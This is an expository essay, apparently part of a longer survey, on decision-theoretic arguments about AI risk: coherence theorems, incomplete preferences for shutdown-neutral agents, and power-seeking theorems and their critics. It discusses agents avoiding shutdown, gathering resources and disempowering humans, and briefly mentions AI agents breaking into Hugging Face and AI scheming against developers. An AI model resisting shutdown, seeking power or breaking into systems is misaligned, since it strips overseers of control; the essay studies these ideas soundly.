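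Every term here is defined, whereas functional decision theory leaves its central term undefined. But S measures a link within the agent's beliefs. It doesn't determine whether two machines compute the same function, and the paper concedes in a footnote that a prior could tie the agent's policy to an environment that doesn't resemble it. The definition therefore can't distinguish a predictor from a lesion. An agent whose prior associates smoking with cancer will treat its own smoking as evidence of cancer and abstain. And because the agent plans from what it has already observed, it takes both boxes when it can see that both are full. Both choices depart from functional decision theory. The paper adopts evidential decision theory instead, and in a footnote sets functional decision theory aside as "hard to formalize in our sequential decision making setup".

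MUPI also makes the agent's behaviour depend heavily on its prior. Yudkowsky and Soares criticised evidential decision theory because an agent with extreme enough beliefs about its own choice can do anything. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves a related result about its own agents: for any deterministic policy and environment, some prior makes that policy the agent's best response. With such a prior, the agent takes any departure from the policy as strong evidence that it is in a low-reward universe, so it never departs from the policy and never learns that this belief is wrong.

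## Coherence theorems: real theorems, and a dispute about which claim they support

Evidential, causal, updateless and functional decision theory all prescribe maximising expected utility, but differ in how to calculate it. Writers on AI risk have often argued that a capable AI system would maximise expected utility whether or not anyone designed it to, because any other way of choosing wastes things the system wants. They cite decades-old theorems that nobody doubts. The dispute is about whether any of those theorems supports this claim.

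### The argument from dominated strategies

Suppose an agent prefers strawberry ice cream to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry, and vanilla to chocolate, and will pay a cent for each swap to a flavor it prefers. A trader who offers it strawberry, chocolate and vanilla in turn collects three cents, and the agent ends up with the vanilla it started with. This series of trades is called a money pump. Keeping the vanilla dominates making the trades, because one strategy dominates another if it is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none.

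The coherence argument generalises from cases like this:

1. Unless an agent acts as if it maximises expected utility, it is liable to follow a dominated strategy. There are theorems that prove this.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will act as if they maximise expected utility.

People who use the argument usually add that such systems would gather resources and resist being shut down, a step that researchers have tried to formalize in a separate group of theorems about power-seeking. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), traced the first premise to a 2007 paper by Stephen Omohundro, quoted versions of it from more than a dozen papers and posts, several by Yudkowsky, and argued that the premise is false.

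### What the theorems prove

The best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, concerns preferences among lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. An agent's preferences fit the maximisation of some expected utility exactly when they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
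- **Transitivity:** if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- **Independence:** if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the remaining probability goes to the same third lottery.
- **Continuity:** if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some mixture of X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

The utilities come from the preferences themselves. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery with chance p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. But an agent might prefer the lottery when p is above 0.7, prefer the certain outcome when p is below 0.3, and in between neither prefer one option nor be indifferent. Completeness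 rules out such agents, because no single number measures how much they want the outcome.

| Theorem | Applies to | Conclusion | About dominated strategies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences among lotteries that satisfy the four axioms | The agent acts as if it maximises expected utility | No |
| Savage | Preferences among acts with uncertain results, under axioms that include completeness | The same, with probabilities that follow from the preferences | No |
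| Complete class | Policies for acting on observations, when preferences among results are complete and transitive | A policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some probabilities, all above zero | Yes |
| Dutch book | Degrees of belief that fix which bets an agent accepts | A bookmaker can guarantee the agent a loss exactly when its beliefs break the laws of probability | Yes, but only for beliefs |

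The complete class theorem comes closest to the first premise. Suppose one policy scores 10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 either way. Tossing a coin between the first two averages 5 in either case, so it dominates the third. The third policy is never the best one, whatever the probability r of rain, because the first averages 10r, the second averages 10(1 − r), and one of these is always at least 5. So no expected-utility maximiser would choose the dominated policy. But the example gives every result a score, which means the agent can already compare any two results, and the theorem doesn't cover agents that can't.

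### Two definitions of "coherence theorem"

Thornley defined coherence theorems as theorems that state the first premise, that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. None of the theorems in the table fits this definition. People also cite Cox's theorem about degrees of belief and the Bolker–Jeffrey theorem, a relative of Savage's, but these don't fit it either. Omohundro claimed to derive expected utility from avoiding exploitation alone, but according to Thornley he overlooked completeness.

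Many of the first comments were about the wording. One critic called the title plainly wrong, since the theorems exist and concern a kind of coherence, and compared it to saying there are no voting impossibility theorems on the grounds that the assumptions of Arrow's theorem (a result about the limits of voting systems) don't always hold. Another commenter preferred Yudkowsky's looser formula, in which if you aren't "shooting yourself in the foot" in some sense X, you have some coherence property Y. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem fits that formula if violating an axiom counts as shooting yourself in the foot. This commenter thought it mattered that the formula isn't fully formal and that readers have to judge what counts.

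Thornley replied that people could use "coherence theorem" for any rough category they liked, but that whatever they substituted for X and Y, either no theorem had that form or the theorem didn't support the conclusion about AI. He seems to be right. If X means breaking one of the four axioms, the theorem is true, but the argument then needs some other reason to expect AI systems to obey the axioms. The critics were also right that "there are no coherence theorems" is a misleading way to state his point.

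A second misunderstanding was resolved more clearly. One critic said that hardly anyone believed the strong claim Thornley was attacking, because a powerful AI could depart from expected utility maximisation in some tiny way that never matters. Thornley apologised for being unclear and said his target was the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility follows a dominated strategy in *at least one possible situation*. Nobody in the thread produced a theorem establishing that claim. An admirer of Yudkowsky's essay on the subject had already written that the "real" coherence theorem was yet to be discovered.

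### Exploiting a gap, and a rule that prevents it

The remaining question was whether a money pump could support the claim without a theorem. Thornley illustrates incomplete preferences with an agent who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. This might be indifference, which most people feel between two pots that each hold $10. An indifferent agent would prefer whichever option had a dollar added to it. But the agent may still have no preference between the egg and the album after a dollar is added to one of them, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

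Let A− be the egg with a dollar taken away. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. No utility function fits these preferences if "no preference" means equal utility, since A and A− would both need the same utility as B. Suppose a trader, using a scheme due to the philosopher Ruth Chang, tells an agent that holds A that it may swap A for B and, if it does, may then swap B for A−.

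| First offer | Second offer | The agent ends with |
|---|---|---|
| refuse | (none) | A |
| accept | refuse | B |
| accept | accept | A− |

Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, so it may accept both. It then has the same egg and one dollar less. A trader who could repeat this a hundred times would make $100.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A for B then can't accept A−, so it keeps B. Refusing A− doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between B and A−.

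Thornley argues that following the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, even in more complicated cases, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A and now faces X and Y. The rule forbids X because X is worse than A. Obeying the rule would go against the agent's preferences only if Y were worse than X. But then both options would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would not have turned down A.

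The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel every step. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent. A is no longer available at the second offer, so accepting A− must be as rational as keeping B, and the first swap must have been the mistake. MacAskill relied on a similar principle in the dispute over Bomb. But Gustafsson is trying to show what rationality requires, while an argument about AI needs the prediction that advanced systems will actually ignore options they have already declined. Thornley sees no reason to expect that of a system that would lose money by doing so.

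Some commenters doubted that the rule preserves the gap in any sense that matters. They said that an agent that sticks to its past choices behaves just like one with complete preferences, and that decision theory is only about behaviour. Thornley answered that the coherence argument predicts nothing until someone specifies what the preferences are about. An agent that pays to trade ice creams in a circle is wasting money if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about the sequence of trades. Once that is specified, an observer can detect a gap from choices alone. If an agent sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and still does so after a dollar is added to the egg, it is not indifferent between them.

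Another commenter pointed out that the rule takes memory the agent might put to better use. Completeness has drawbacks too. When a critic asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful system with incomplete preferences, someone suggested a system for which comparing everything with everything else would take too many resources, one that copies human values along with their gaps, and one trained to do nothing in unfamiliar situations.

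### The case for committing to complete preferences

Preference gaps have a practical use. Thornley has proposed training AI systems to have no preference between futures in which they shut down at different times, so that they have no reason to spend resources hastening or delaying shutdown. The proposal fails if capable agents tend to close these gaps.

*Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argued that they do. Wentworth had defended incomplete preferences four years earlier, before Nate Soares changed his mind. In the paper's example, David and John share a pizza and swap it for another only when both prefer the new one. David likes anchovy best, then pepperoni, then mushroom. John likes pepperoni best, then mushroom, then anchovy. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but as a pair they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Pepperoni corresponds to A, mushroom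 to A− and anchovy to B.

The two vetoes leave John and David worse off. John blocks a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David blocks one from anchovy to pepperoni, although the two swaps together would take them from mushroom to pepperoni. So before any offers arrive, they sign a contract under which John gives up his veto on the first swap with some probability, and David gives up his on the second with some other probability. They set the two probabilities so that anchovy comes up as often as before. The utilities below are from the post, and the frequencies are invented to show the effect.

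| Pizza | David's utility | John's utility | How often before | How often after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 30% | 20% |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 30% | 30% |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 40% | 50% |

David's average rises from 2.0 to 2.1 and John's from 2.1 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell claim that the same trick works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third. Such an agent has an incentive to commit itself to more complete preferences, and its preferences fit a utility function only when no such pattern remains. They conclude that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximising utility.

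They describe this as an intuitive argument for someone else to make rigorous, and list several holes in it. One is that David and John trade without thinking about the future but sign a contract for the sake of it. If offers are swaps between specific pizzas, a topping neither of them likes may be worth having because someone else will trade sausage for it, and its value changes as time runs out. If the two disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no pair of probabilities that suits both.

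Picturing an agent with gaps as a David and a John has a mathematical basis, though the agent needn't literally contain them. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, removed completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and proved that a set of expected utilities, rather than a single one, represents the remaining preferences. Nau had to strengthen another axiom to make every member of the set an ordinary pair of probabilities and utilities. The set can be thought of as a committee whose unanimous preferences are the agent's preferences. The theorem doesn't determine what the agent does when the committee's members disagree. David and John keep the pizza they have, while Thornley's agent may pick either option as long as it obeys his rule.

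Who is right about dominated strategies depends on that difference. Suppose an agent holding A can swap it for B and then swap B for A+, the egg with an extra dollar. An agent that moves only to options it prefers will refuse the first swap and miss the dollar. Thornley pointed out this flaw in a policy that Wentworth once suggested. But Thornley's rule, as worded, doesn't prevent the mistake either, because it restricts an agent only after the agent has turned something down, and here the mistake is the first choice.

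### Petersen's formal statement

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen, 2023) solves this problem by having the agent compare whole plans. Its rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, considers the plans that are acceptable when the agent chooses, and lets the agent follow any that was not strictly dominated earlier by another of those plans. In the first egg example, the plans lead to A, B and A−, and the rule eliminates A−. In the second, they lead to A, B and A+, and the rule eliminates A. In both cases, the agent can choose either of the remaining two.

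Petersen called such an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences can never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit that. Petersen proved that agents following the rule meet both conditions, even when they are uncertain about what will happen. The proofs don't require fully transitive preferences, only that no cycle contains a strict preference.

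The result holds for several ways of planning. For an agent that reconsiders its plan at every step, Petersen had to assume that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. This assumption fails in some Newcomb-like problems. A separate proof, for agents that predict their own later choices and reason backwards, doesn't need it. Agents that stick to their original plan avoid dominated plans by construction. Petersen compares them to the forum's "updateless" agents.

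When a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell had gone wrong, Petersen named two assumptions. Their agent looks only one trade ahead, and it gives up its current option only for one it prefers. An agent without these restrictions can avoid dominated strategies and still have gaps in its preferences, so the general claim that undominated behaviour implies utility maximisation is false. Wentworth replied a couple of months later, after working through the post, and did not dispute the theorems about dominated strategies. The pizza argument still applies to agents that choose as David and John do.

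Wentworth's objection concerned "trammelling", the worry that gaps in an agent's preferences close in practice as its choices add up. Petersen had argued that this doesn't happen when the agent knows its options in advance. A mule that can't compare hay with water may pick hay at random and start walking towards it. An onlooker can then predict where the mule will end up, but this doesn't show that it ever preferred hay. Wentworth thought this argument missed what matters for shutdown. If an agent picks a plan at random when switched on, and then acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan, all the trammelling has happened at the start. If the plan involves staying on, the agent might then stop people from pressing its shutdown button.

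Petersen answered that the initial freedom is intended. An agent that finds several plans equally acceptable has no reason to shift probability from one to another, and Thornley's proposal tries to produce this attitude. Other parts of the proposal are supposed to keep the agent from touching the button.

The two eventually traced much of the disagreement to the word "preference", which Petersen used for the preferences that go into the choice rule and Wentworth used for revealed preferences, which an observer could infer from the agent's behaviour. Wentworth then restated the question as whether a capable agent following Petersen's rule would still have a gap in its *revealed* preferences. Petersen said that choices usually fit many different preferences, and had not yet worked out how an agent would behave under both this rule and the rest of Thornley's conditions. The exchange ended with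 the question much clearer but still open.

Surprises can close some gaps in an agent's preferences. If an agent gives up A for B, expecting no further choices, and then unexpectedly gets a chance to swap B for A−, it must keep B because it has already turned down A. It then acts as if it preferred B to A−. Petersen proved a limit on this for cases without chance events. If the options are sorted into classes so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none in different classes, at least as many options as there are classes remain open to free choice, however many surprises follow. With eggs and albums there are two classes, so the agent stays free to choose between the best egg and the best album.

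Work on agents with gaps continues in philosophy journals. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, examine the principle that a rational agent must prefer one gamble to another if it offers better chances of good results. Gaps make this principle contentious. Suppose one gamble gives A on heads and B on tails, and another gives B on heads and A− on tails. The first offers better chances because the second has A− in place of A. Yet however the coin lands, the agent has no preference between the two gambles' results.

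A later defender of completeness made a more modest claim than Wentworth and Lorell's. This commenter argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, someone could build an equally powerful agent with complete ones, which would often be simpler and more natural. Petersen's theorems don't contradict this claim, which is about the agents that people or training processes are likely to produce.

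### Does maximising expected utility rule anything out?

Thornley holds that an agent can avoid waste without maximising expected utility. In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah made what looks like the opposite complaint, that every agent maximises expected utility, whatever it does. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to any history in which it makes exactly those twitches and 0 to every other history. So the fact that a system maximises some utility function doesn't imply that it pursues goals in any ordinary sense, let alone that it is dangerous.

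The two complaints are compatible because they concern utility functions over different things. Shah's utility function applies to whole histories of the world and only has to fit observed behaviour. Thornley's agent has preferences among particular things, such as eggs and albums, and no utility function over those things fits its preferences. Likewise, the ice-cream trader does not count as wasteful if it wanted that exact series of trades.

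Shah also supported the point by considering a universe without chance, where an AI could predict everything. Most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would not apply there, and the theorem would add little beyond transitivity, which means that an AI that prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Shah argued that the case for AI risk should be just as strong in such a universe, but that it would be strange if one could infer a threat to humanity from transitivity.

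The post *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* called Shah's argument "technically sound" but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Others questioned whether Yudkowsky had made the claim Shah was refuting. One reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean that *if* an agent pursues goals, expected utility is the right way to model it. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim, whatever Yudkowsky had intended, and that Shah's own post had denied only that the theorems prove the danger, not that the danger exists.

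Katja Grace of AI Impacts tried to connect coherence to goal-directed behaviour in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). Grace accepted that an agent could be coherent without pursuing goals, but objected that Shah had argued about what is logically possible when the important question is what is likely. A pressure towards coherence can make some behaviour more common without ruling any out.

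Grace also argued that an agent can look coherent without being so. For example, an assistant program might buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week, switch to a $7 one that adds morning classes, and then save $1 by agreeing that the user will go only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with morning classes they can't attend. Some utility function ranks this sequence highest. But if the program's goal is for its user to have a good membership and more money, it is failing at that goal and has a reason to change. Grace compares two couples, each sitting in a parked car. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to drive to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same for now, but the second will probably drive off once its passengers settle their argument.

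According to Grace, this pressure can come from the agent itself, its designers, or competition with less wasteful agents. She guesses that agents that reform will keep roughly the aims they started with and pursue them more effectively, and will seldom turn into twitching robots. She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is, and humans still make inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

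Grace imagines a creature that doesn't mind whether it buys a red ball at any price between ten and fifteen blue balls, and she expects it to settle on a single price, perhaps twelve. On Thornley's later argument, though, a creature whose attitude doesn't change as the price rises from ten to fifteen has a preferential gap, and no money pump will push it towards twelve if it never accepts anything worse than an offer it has declined. The pressure Grace describes may well remove circular preferences without removing preferential gaps.

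Once Shah and Grace set out their claims, they no longer disagreed about logic. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that coherence is consistent with any behaviour and doesn't logically require goals. Their remaining disagreement is about what kinds of agents people will build.

The argument resumed in 2026 in the comments on Shah's post. A commenter called Shah's objection irrelevant in practice because reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems by scoring the results of their actions, would eliminate any system that valued going round in circles. The commenter cited the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and argued that they could do so because training had made them coherent enough to get results.

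A reply split the coherence argument into two parts. The first is that an AI system will care about outcomes, which the argument must give a reason for. The second is that a very capable system that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things to secure them. The theorems bear at most on the second part. Companies train AI systems by scoring results, which is a good reason to believe the first part, but they could partly change this practice. A forum essay from May 2026 argues that developers could also train systems to care about how they act, for instance by giving a trading program a preference for legal trades over illegal ones. It estimates very roughly that this might double the cost of training. The reply's writer nevertheless expects powerful AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes, and faulted the coherence argument's defenders for assuming this without arguing for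 it.

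## Power-seeking theorems: a complete proof, and a dispute about what it applies to

A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and one whose only goal is to see smiling faces would both do better with more computers, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with very different goals would therefore try to gain resources and keep running. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence, meaning that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an extreme case in which an agent told to prove the Riemann hypothesis turns the planet, and everyone on it, into computing machinery.

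Sceptics replied that such stories attribute human instincts to machines. In a 2019 debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador said that killing everyone would be the best strategy in almost no scenario. Both his claim and the claim that most goals favour gaining resources are about a share of possible cases, but neither side had defined the set of goals or said how to count them. An earlier formal treatment by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares assumed that the agent's utility depends on "resources". *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) dropped that assumption and defined both power and "most goals".

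### Power as average success

Their setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of moving from one state to another under each action. The agent can see which state it is in. A reward function R assigns each state a number, the reward the agent receives whenever it is there. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.5, for example, a reward counts half as much if it comes one step later. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns a higher discounted total. Turner and colleagues ask what would be optimal in the same environment under many different reward functions.

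They take power to be the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the highest total that an agent starting in state s can earn under R. Then

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average over R of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't influence that reward. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

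Turner's forum post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* illustrates this with a small game. An agent can eat candy or wait. If it eats the candy, it stays in that state for good. If it waits, it then chooses between chocolate and a hug, and stays with its choice.

```
start ---> candy
  |
  +------> wait ---> chocolate
             |
             +-----> hug
```

Each state gets a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent that has taken the candy has no choices left and averages 1/2 per step, so the POWER of that state is 1/2. An agent that has waited can take the better of two random rewards, which averages 2/3, so waiting leads to more POWER.

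Whether waiting is also optimal depends on the rewards. Let c be the reward for candy, w the reward for the waiting state, and m the larger of the rewards for chocolate and a hug. Waiting is better when (1 − γ)w + γm is greater than c. Since c is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below a given number in that range is that number. The share of reward functions that favour waiting is therefore the average of the left-hand side:

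(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

An agent that cares almost entirely about the next step chooses to wait with half of all reward functions, and one that cares about the distant future does so with two-thirds. The second figure is two-thirds because only the final state matters in the long run, each of the three final states is equally likely to be the best, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting.

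Now let candy stand for shutdown. If shutdown is one of 1,000 final states, it is the best state for only one in 1,000 reward functions. In Pac-Man, a ghost's touch leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can reach thousands of other lasting outcomes, so avoiding the ghosts is best for most reward functions.

### What "most" counts

Early versions of the theorems assumed that rewards were independent and identically distributed. A sceptic could object that designers don't choose rewards at random and might, for example, reward only candy. Turner and colleagues later replaced the assumption with an argument from symmetry that works for any starting reward function.

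Suppose the three final states are worth 9, 5 and 1, in some order, and the agent cares only about the long run. There are six ways to assign these numbers to the states.

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 | candy |
| 9 | 1 | 5 | candy |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | wait |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | wait |
| 1 | 9 | 5 | wait |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | wait |

Waiting wins in four of the six cases. We can show that it wins at least half without listing them all. Swapping the numbers assigned to candy and chocolate turns every assignment that favours candy into one that favours waiting, and never turns two different assignments into the same one. So at least as many assignments favour waiting as favour candy.

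The general theorem extends this result to larger environments. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. Then, under some further conditions on how the states connect, at least as many permutations of any reward function make the first action optimal as make the second optimal. In the theorem, "most" means only this, so it allows a tie. The count weights every permutation equally, though Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that some may be likelier than others in practice.

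### A title that claims more than the theorem

In his first forum post, Turner claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy and Rohin Shah pointed out that Turner had misread one of the results, and Turner softened the claim in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*. He still thought there was a good chance a fully general theorem existed, but later found counterexamples.

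In one of them, going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to a state with POWER 2/3, but north is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Going north keeps every long-run option open, but it is a detour for an agent whose favourite option is also available by going north-east, so an agent may have a good reason to choose the state with less POWER.

Another reader accepted that the theorems proved something useful but objected to how people might use them. The reader argued that the theorems don't cover states where the agent can undo its action, that the paper gave no simple description of the environments they do cover, and that nobody should cite the paper as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner answered that the paper made no such claim, but admitted that one sentence was poorly worded and rewrote it. The conclusion now says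 that the results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. The reader replied that the title could still give the impression that they do.

The objection about reversible actions is fair for the theorem about keeping options open. A second theorem, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, concerns where they end up rather than which way they go first. A robot that can idle anywhere in a room will tend not to stay forever on one particular spot, though it may well cross it. Shutdown is different because the robot can't leave it, so an agent that would rather end up elsewhere must never enter it.

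One commenter doubted the framing more than the mathematics, and suggested that the same theorems could support the reassuring headline that optimal agents will avoid irreversible changes because they tend to keep their options open. Turner replied that agents keep options open to use them, and that every route through a branching tree ends at a point with no options left. But the commenter is right more broadly that two people with opposite views on AI risk could read these theorems without the surrounding prose and each feel confirmed.

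### Optimal policies and trained systems

Applying the theorems to real AI requires the modelling assumption that trained systems resemble optimal policies. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise, but warned that learned policies are rarely optimal.

In an exchange on LessWrong, a commenter argued that studying optimal policies was worse than inaccurate, because a truly optimal policy for anything like the real world would need infinite computing power and would amount to a cheat sheet with the right answer to every situation, not a skill. The commenter knew almost nothing about optimal play in the strategy game StarCraft, but was still confident that AlphaStar, an AI system that plays it, would not take over the world. Turner compared the theory to a physicist's spherical cow, a simple model that can later be made more realistic. Turner also argued that if most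 goals are easier to achieve without being shut down, a capable agent could notice this without being optimal.

Years later Turner added a note to the exchange, saying that the commenter had been "very right" and that failing to listen had made Turner's work much less useful. Turner still thought the theorems were interesting as results about agents that plan using an internal utility function, but not as results about optimal policies for a reward function. The two have resolved this part of the dispute by the standard set out at the start.

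Turner had changed his mind about what reward does. In the theorems, the agent tries to maximise reward. Turner argues that in modern training, reward mainly controls how strongly each experience changes the network. A trained system may end up pursuing something else, or have nothing that deserves to be called a goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent also learned to pursue keys for their own sake, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. So even someone who knows the reward function exactly may not know which goal the trained agent has.

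### Does a count of goals predict anything?

Even if one sets reward aside and counts the goals an agent might end up with, the theorems don't establish how likely each goal is. The philosopher Thorstad calls permutations "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them.

Thorstad's example is a person who could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and who values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. These values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways, and 18 of them make a crime the best option. Nobody would infer from this that the person is lucky not to be a criminal. Adding more possible crimes would increase the number of assignments that favor crime without making the person any more likely to have such values. Thorstad thinks the same holds for an AI system with even an imperfect ability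 to learn values from imperfect training.

This is a sound objection to using the count alone as a forecast, but it doesn't show that training will produce good values. Turner and colleagues had already acknowledged that designers try to specify good reward functions, but added that it may be hard to find ones that don't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad's reply relies partly on language models' grasp of morality. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence trying to cure cancer as fast as possible, and to say whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and explained why. This is evidence that the model interpreted the instruction sensibly, but a conversation is weak evidence of how an agent would act after long training that rewards results.

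An experiment with addition tests the inference from counting more directly. Turner discusses it in the 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, quoting Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. Researchers trained a neural network to add two four-digit numbers, using 992 example problems. There are 100 million such problems, so an astronomical number of functions give the right answers to those 992 and wrong answers to nearly all the rest. If training picked one of these functions at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. But networks do learn to add numbers they haven't seen.

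Belrose and Pope were criticising a different counting argument, that training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against their developers because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honesty. But the experiment also weakens any attempt to read the share of reward functions in the power-seeking theorems as a probability. Training strongly favours some functions over others, so forecasters have to specify which ones. The chest and addition experiments bear on this part of the modelling claim, but they don't measure whether trained systems resist shutdown or seek resources.

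### Retargetable decision-makers

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the theory's assumption that decision-makers are optimal. They consider any process that takes a parameter and produces a decision. The process is retargetable if changing the parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another that is at least as large.

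One example is a process whose setting is a whole number from 1 to 6. It chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so five of the six settings lead to B. The process is retargetable because swapping 1 with any other number redirects it from A to B. The theorem shows that most settings of a retargetable process lead to the larger set of outcomes. It doesn't apply to a process that chooses A whatever the number, because that process can't be redirected. If a retargetable player can reach more outcomes by staying alive than by dying, most settings lead the player to survive.

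The new theorems cover agents that maximise utility, agents that minimise it, and agents that think of a few plans at random and choose the best. They no longer require the agent to see the whole state, and under certain assumptions they also apply to systems trained by reinforcement learning. This answers much of the complaint about optimal policies, since the result never depended on the agent acting optimally.

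It doesn't answer the complaint about counting. Developers don't choose the parameter at random, whether it is a reward function, a set of training data or something else. In an exchange with a commenter named Elstner, readers agreed that Turner's theorems concern what happens when one selects from an ensemble of possible agents, which is weaker than saying that a particular trained agent will probably seek power. One of them thought that later work by Victoria Krakovna comes closer to the stronger claim. Krakovna and János Kramár's 2023 paper extends the theory to trained agents, and its title states that power-seeking "can be" probable and predictive for them.

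### From keeping options open to catastrophe

An agent can avoid shutdown without harming anyone. Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents that care about the distant future tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". They wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when policies that seek POWER take power from others.

Thorstad had questioned the step to catastrophe in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and his 2026 paper divides instrumental convergence into claims of increasing strength:

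- Certain things, such as money, would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue those things.
- They will probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Similarly, an agent whose goal is to save whales can seek a better position from which to save them. The theorems support a version of the first claim. The argument about catastrophe depends on the third, which a theorem that doesn't specify the agent's goals can't establish.

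Thorstad also asks what happens if designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there. In the candy game, for example, if an agent that takes the candy can then choose among three flavours and stays with its choice for good, there are now five final states. Waiting leads to only two of them, so the share of reward functions that favour waiting in the long run falls from two-thirds to two-fifths.

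If the theorems predict what real agents will do, designers could keep those agents harmless by building a Dreamland. A defender would probably reply that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are alike and value them about equally. Thorstad sympathises with that reply but points out that it abandons the method of counting states. If many similar states should count as one, someone has to decide which states the agent would regard as similar, but the theorems take the list of states as given.

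A reviewer of Turner's forum post had earlier made a related criticism, that the model treats each state as a single object with no parts. The reviewer preferred to start from the structure of the world. In a strategy game with hundreds of units and buildings, what happens far in the future depends mainly on a few stocks of resources, so players with distant aims will compete for those stocks. Turner agreed. A theory of this kind could explain why resources matter without depending on how the modeller lists the states, but the reviewer offered it as a research direction, not a theorem.

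In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposes that an agent's basic desires are selected at random and asks which choices instrumental rationality then favours. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and another towards preserving one's present desires. Thorstad reports that Gallow also finds a tendency to keep options open, but denies that this gives agents a general reason to disempower humans, because a world without people to interact with might offer fewer options. Gallow thinks nobody can show that AI systems will seek power in a dangerous way without assuming more about what those systems are like and what they want.

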